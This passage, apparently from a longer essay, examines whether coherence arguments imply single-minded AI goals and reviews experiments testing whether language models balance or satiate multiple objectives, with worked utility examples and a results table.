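*Comment on Coherence arguments* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace thinks coherence arguments support a pressure towards such behaviour, as her title indicates. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a "coherence force" that pushes minds towards coherence, all else being equal. This force may be so weak that it often makes no difference, and it would act only on agents whose own choices might frustrate their preferences.

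This is the most defensible version of the argument, but it makes coherence an empirical hypothesis about how AI systems develop. The strength of the pressure depends on how much an inconsistent system loses and whether it or its developers notice. The argument also gives no reason to expect one set of goals instead of another. An agent with cyclic preferences among three cities could become consistent by adopting any of the six possible rankings.

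### One good without limit

A common example in AI safety is an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If its utility is the number of paperclips, its preferences rank every outcome, contain no cycles and satisfy expected utility theory, so it is fully coherent. Yudkowsky accepts that the coherence theorem does not settle which things to value or how much.

A coherent agent has to exchange goods at a consistent rate only within a single set of opportunities, though his example of Alice may suggest that the rate must be constant. Suppose Alice's utility is the number of apples times the number of oranges, apples cost $1 and she has $12. If oranges also cost $1, she buys six of each, and acts as if an orange were worth one apple. If oranges cost $3, she buys six apples and two oranges, and acts as if an orange were worth three apples. She wastes nothing in either case.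 A shopper with the utility function x² + y², who buys 12 apples when oranges cost $3, also wastes nothing. So an agent can avoid waste whether its marginal rate of substitution falls or rises.

Convexity would not stop the paperclip maker either, because its preferences are already convex. A mixture of two bundles always contains at least as many paperclips as whichever bundle has fewer. People who worry about single-minded AI systems therefore need a more specific condition than convexity. They may want balance, so that an agent with plenty of one good gives up a lot of it for a little of another, or satiation, so that the agent stops when it has enough.

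Balance and satiation are different properties. An agent with the utility function xy wants both goods but never has enough of either. An agent with the utility function −(x − 5)² − y² is satisfied with five units of x and wants no y. Both agents are coherent even though each lacks one of the properties, so coherence implies neither. Developers have to train AI systems to have these properties, or check whether they do.

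*Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes training AI systems with concave utility functions, so that having enough of one thing makes other goals more attractive. For example, if the reward is √x + √y, ten units of one good score about 3.2, while five of each score about 4.5. If the reward is x + y, both score 10, and if x counts slightly more than y, the best policy is to ignore y. But a trained system may not pursue exactly what its training rewarded, so developers also need to observe how it behaves.

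### Benchmarks for balance

Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built small grid worlds to test for balance and satiation. In some, an agent loses points for having too much food or drink as well as too little. The most demanding of these also requires the agent to collect both gold and silver, which bring diminishing returns, and Pihlakas relates this requirement to convex indifference curves. He mentions left and right shoes as goods that would require even more balance, but has not built a world with them.

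He compared agents that moved at random, agents that followed handwritten rules, and nine versions of agents that learned by trial and error for about a million steps. He also tested the language model GPT-4o mini. The scores are averages from worlds whose layout changed between episodes.

| Task | Random moves | Best of the nine learners | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
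| Keep food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink within ranges | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, and collect gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

The best learners and the language model, GPT-4o mini, collected food very well when more was always better, but did little or no better than random movement when there was a limit. Because a random agent has no preferences, scores close to its own suggest that the others had not learned the task, and don't show that they preferred extremes. GPT-4o mini also had only one trial per task. In the last task, penalties for food and drink seem to account for most of the score, so we can't tell whether an agent balanced gold against silver.

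In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the amounts and rewards as text, without the map. Each model completed ten trials of 100 steps on each of four tasks. In one task, a model could collect up to ten units per step, divided between two objectives with diminishing returns.

In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with divisions such as 3 and 7, then 6 and 4. From step 11 it collected ten units of A and no B at every step, and it finished with 1,076 of A and 154 of B. If each total were worth its square root, this outcome would score about 45 and an equal division about 50. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that both models frequently neglected one objective in this way. Performance improved a lot when the prompt included a hint about balance, but GPT-4o mini still ended one of those trials with 125 of A and 1,105 of B.

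Another task set a target for each of two quantities. Both models largely succeeded when they had only one quantity to control, but often went far past a target when they had two. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added to the second quantity, until it was adding 325 units in a single step and was almost 11,000 above the target.

These failures matter for safety whatever their cause, but they are weak evidence about preferences. The models often did well at first and failed later, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest they may have been copying their own recent actions. Another suggestion is that developers train models on summed rewards. A model that added up the two objectives would be indifferent between ten units of A and five of each, so its preferences would be convex. The balancing task cannot distinguish this model from one that prefers extremes, because ten units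 per step, exchanged one for one, amount to a budget at fixed prices.

Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta announce a benchmark with complementary goods in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments. It would be a harder test of balance, because a model that collected only one of the goods, such as left shoes without right ones, would gain almost nothing.

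### Consistency tests on language models

Other researchers test language models for consistency directly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an early experiment from 2023 in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, food, and sharing with others. It averaged above 0.997 in every area on an efficiency index where 1 means no violations of GARP. People in comparable experiments scored lower.

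Each of Chen's budgets covered only two goods, so the purchases could not have revealed a cycle of strict preferences. They also could not have refuted convexity without violating GARP, because prices within each budget were fixed. *Revealed Rationality* recommends richer tests, which are much easier to run on language models than on people. For example, a model could answer thousands of questions about budgets with ten goods.

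Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, sampled sets of three outcomes and measured how often a language model's pairwise choices among them formed a cycle. Larger models had fewer cycles. The researchers also fitted a Thurstonian utility model, which gives each outcome an average utility with some random variation. It predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

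Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent preferences as they grow. The decline in cycles is evidence against random choice, which would produce cycles in a quarter of sets of three options, since two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices are cyclic. But as Birnbaum's model shows, occasional errors produce cycles even when the ranking is fixed. Larger models may therefore produce fewer cycles because they make fewer errors, even if their preferences are no more orderly.

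The method could detect non-convex preferences if the outcomes included two extremes and a mixture of them, because it doesn't require the mixture to have a higher utility than the worse extreme. With outcomes that can't be mixed, such as the election of one candidate or another, it tests only for consistency.

### Wording, order and roles

A model's choices can also depend on how the question is presented. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between a short-term and a long-term option. The researchers asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and also changed the labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y". At some time horizons, most models nearly always gave the same answer under both sets of labels, but at others several model families were less consistent. Across eight ways of describing the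 situation, some models' preference for the long-term option shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others' barely changed.

A model with no preferences can still choose in a cycle if it is sensitive to the order of the options. If a model always picks the first option, and the questions are "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It will also seem to have non-convex preferences if each question lists an extreme bundle before the mixture. Researchers can detect this order effect by asking every question in both orders.

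*Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling models to answer as, for example, an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results of such tests are "prompt-, model-, version-, and domain-sensitive". It also points out that revealed preference theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets, while these tests treat a prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase.

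It is therefore unclear whose preferences a test measures. If a model answers as an economist in some rounds and a biologist in others, its combined answers may be inconsistent even though each role is consistent. The same can happen with the purchases of a household that has two shoppers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for a similar view, that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one.

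*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing convexity. The researchers estimated how several language models trade average return against risk in a portfolio. The indifference curves sloped upwards, meaning that the models required a higher return to accept more risk, and were approximately convex. The researchers also tested the models' choices for properties such as completeness and transitivity. The models resembled textbook rational agents in their consistency about economic content, which the researchers distinguish from insensitivity to economically irrelevant features.

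Curves estimated like this can in principle reveal non-convex preferences, so the result is some evidence for convexity in this setting. The strength of that evidence depends on the estimation method. A standard formula in finance, average return minus a multiple of the variance, makes the curves convex for anyone who dislikes risk, just as Thurstone's logarithms made his curves convex regardless of his subject's answers. Even if a model balances risk against return, it may neglect one of two goals in another task.

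A more direct test would have a model choose between each extreme bundle and an even mixture, like the test for shoppers described earlier, and repeat the questions with the options in both orders and in several wordings. Researchers would also need to run the test over many steps, with the model's choices actually changing what it has. The models in *BioBlue* often balanced their objectives at first, so their early answers would not have reliably predicted what they did by step 100.
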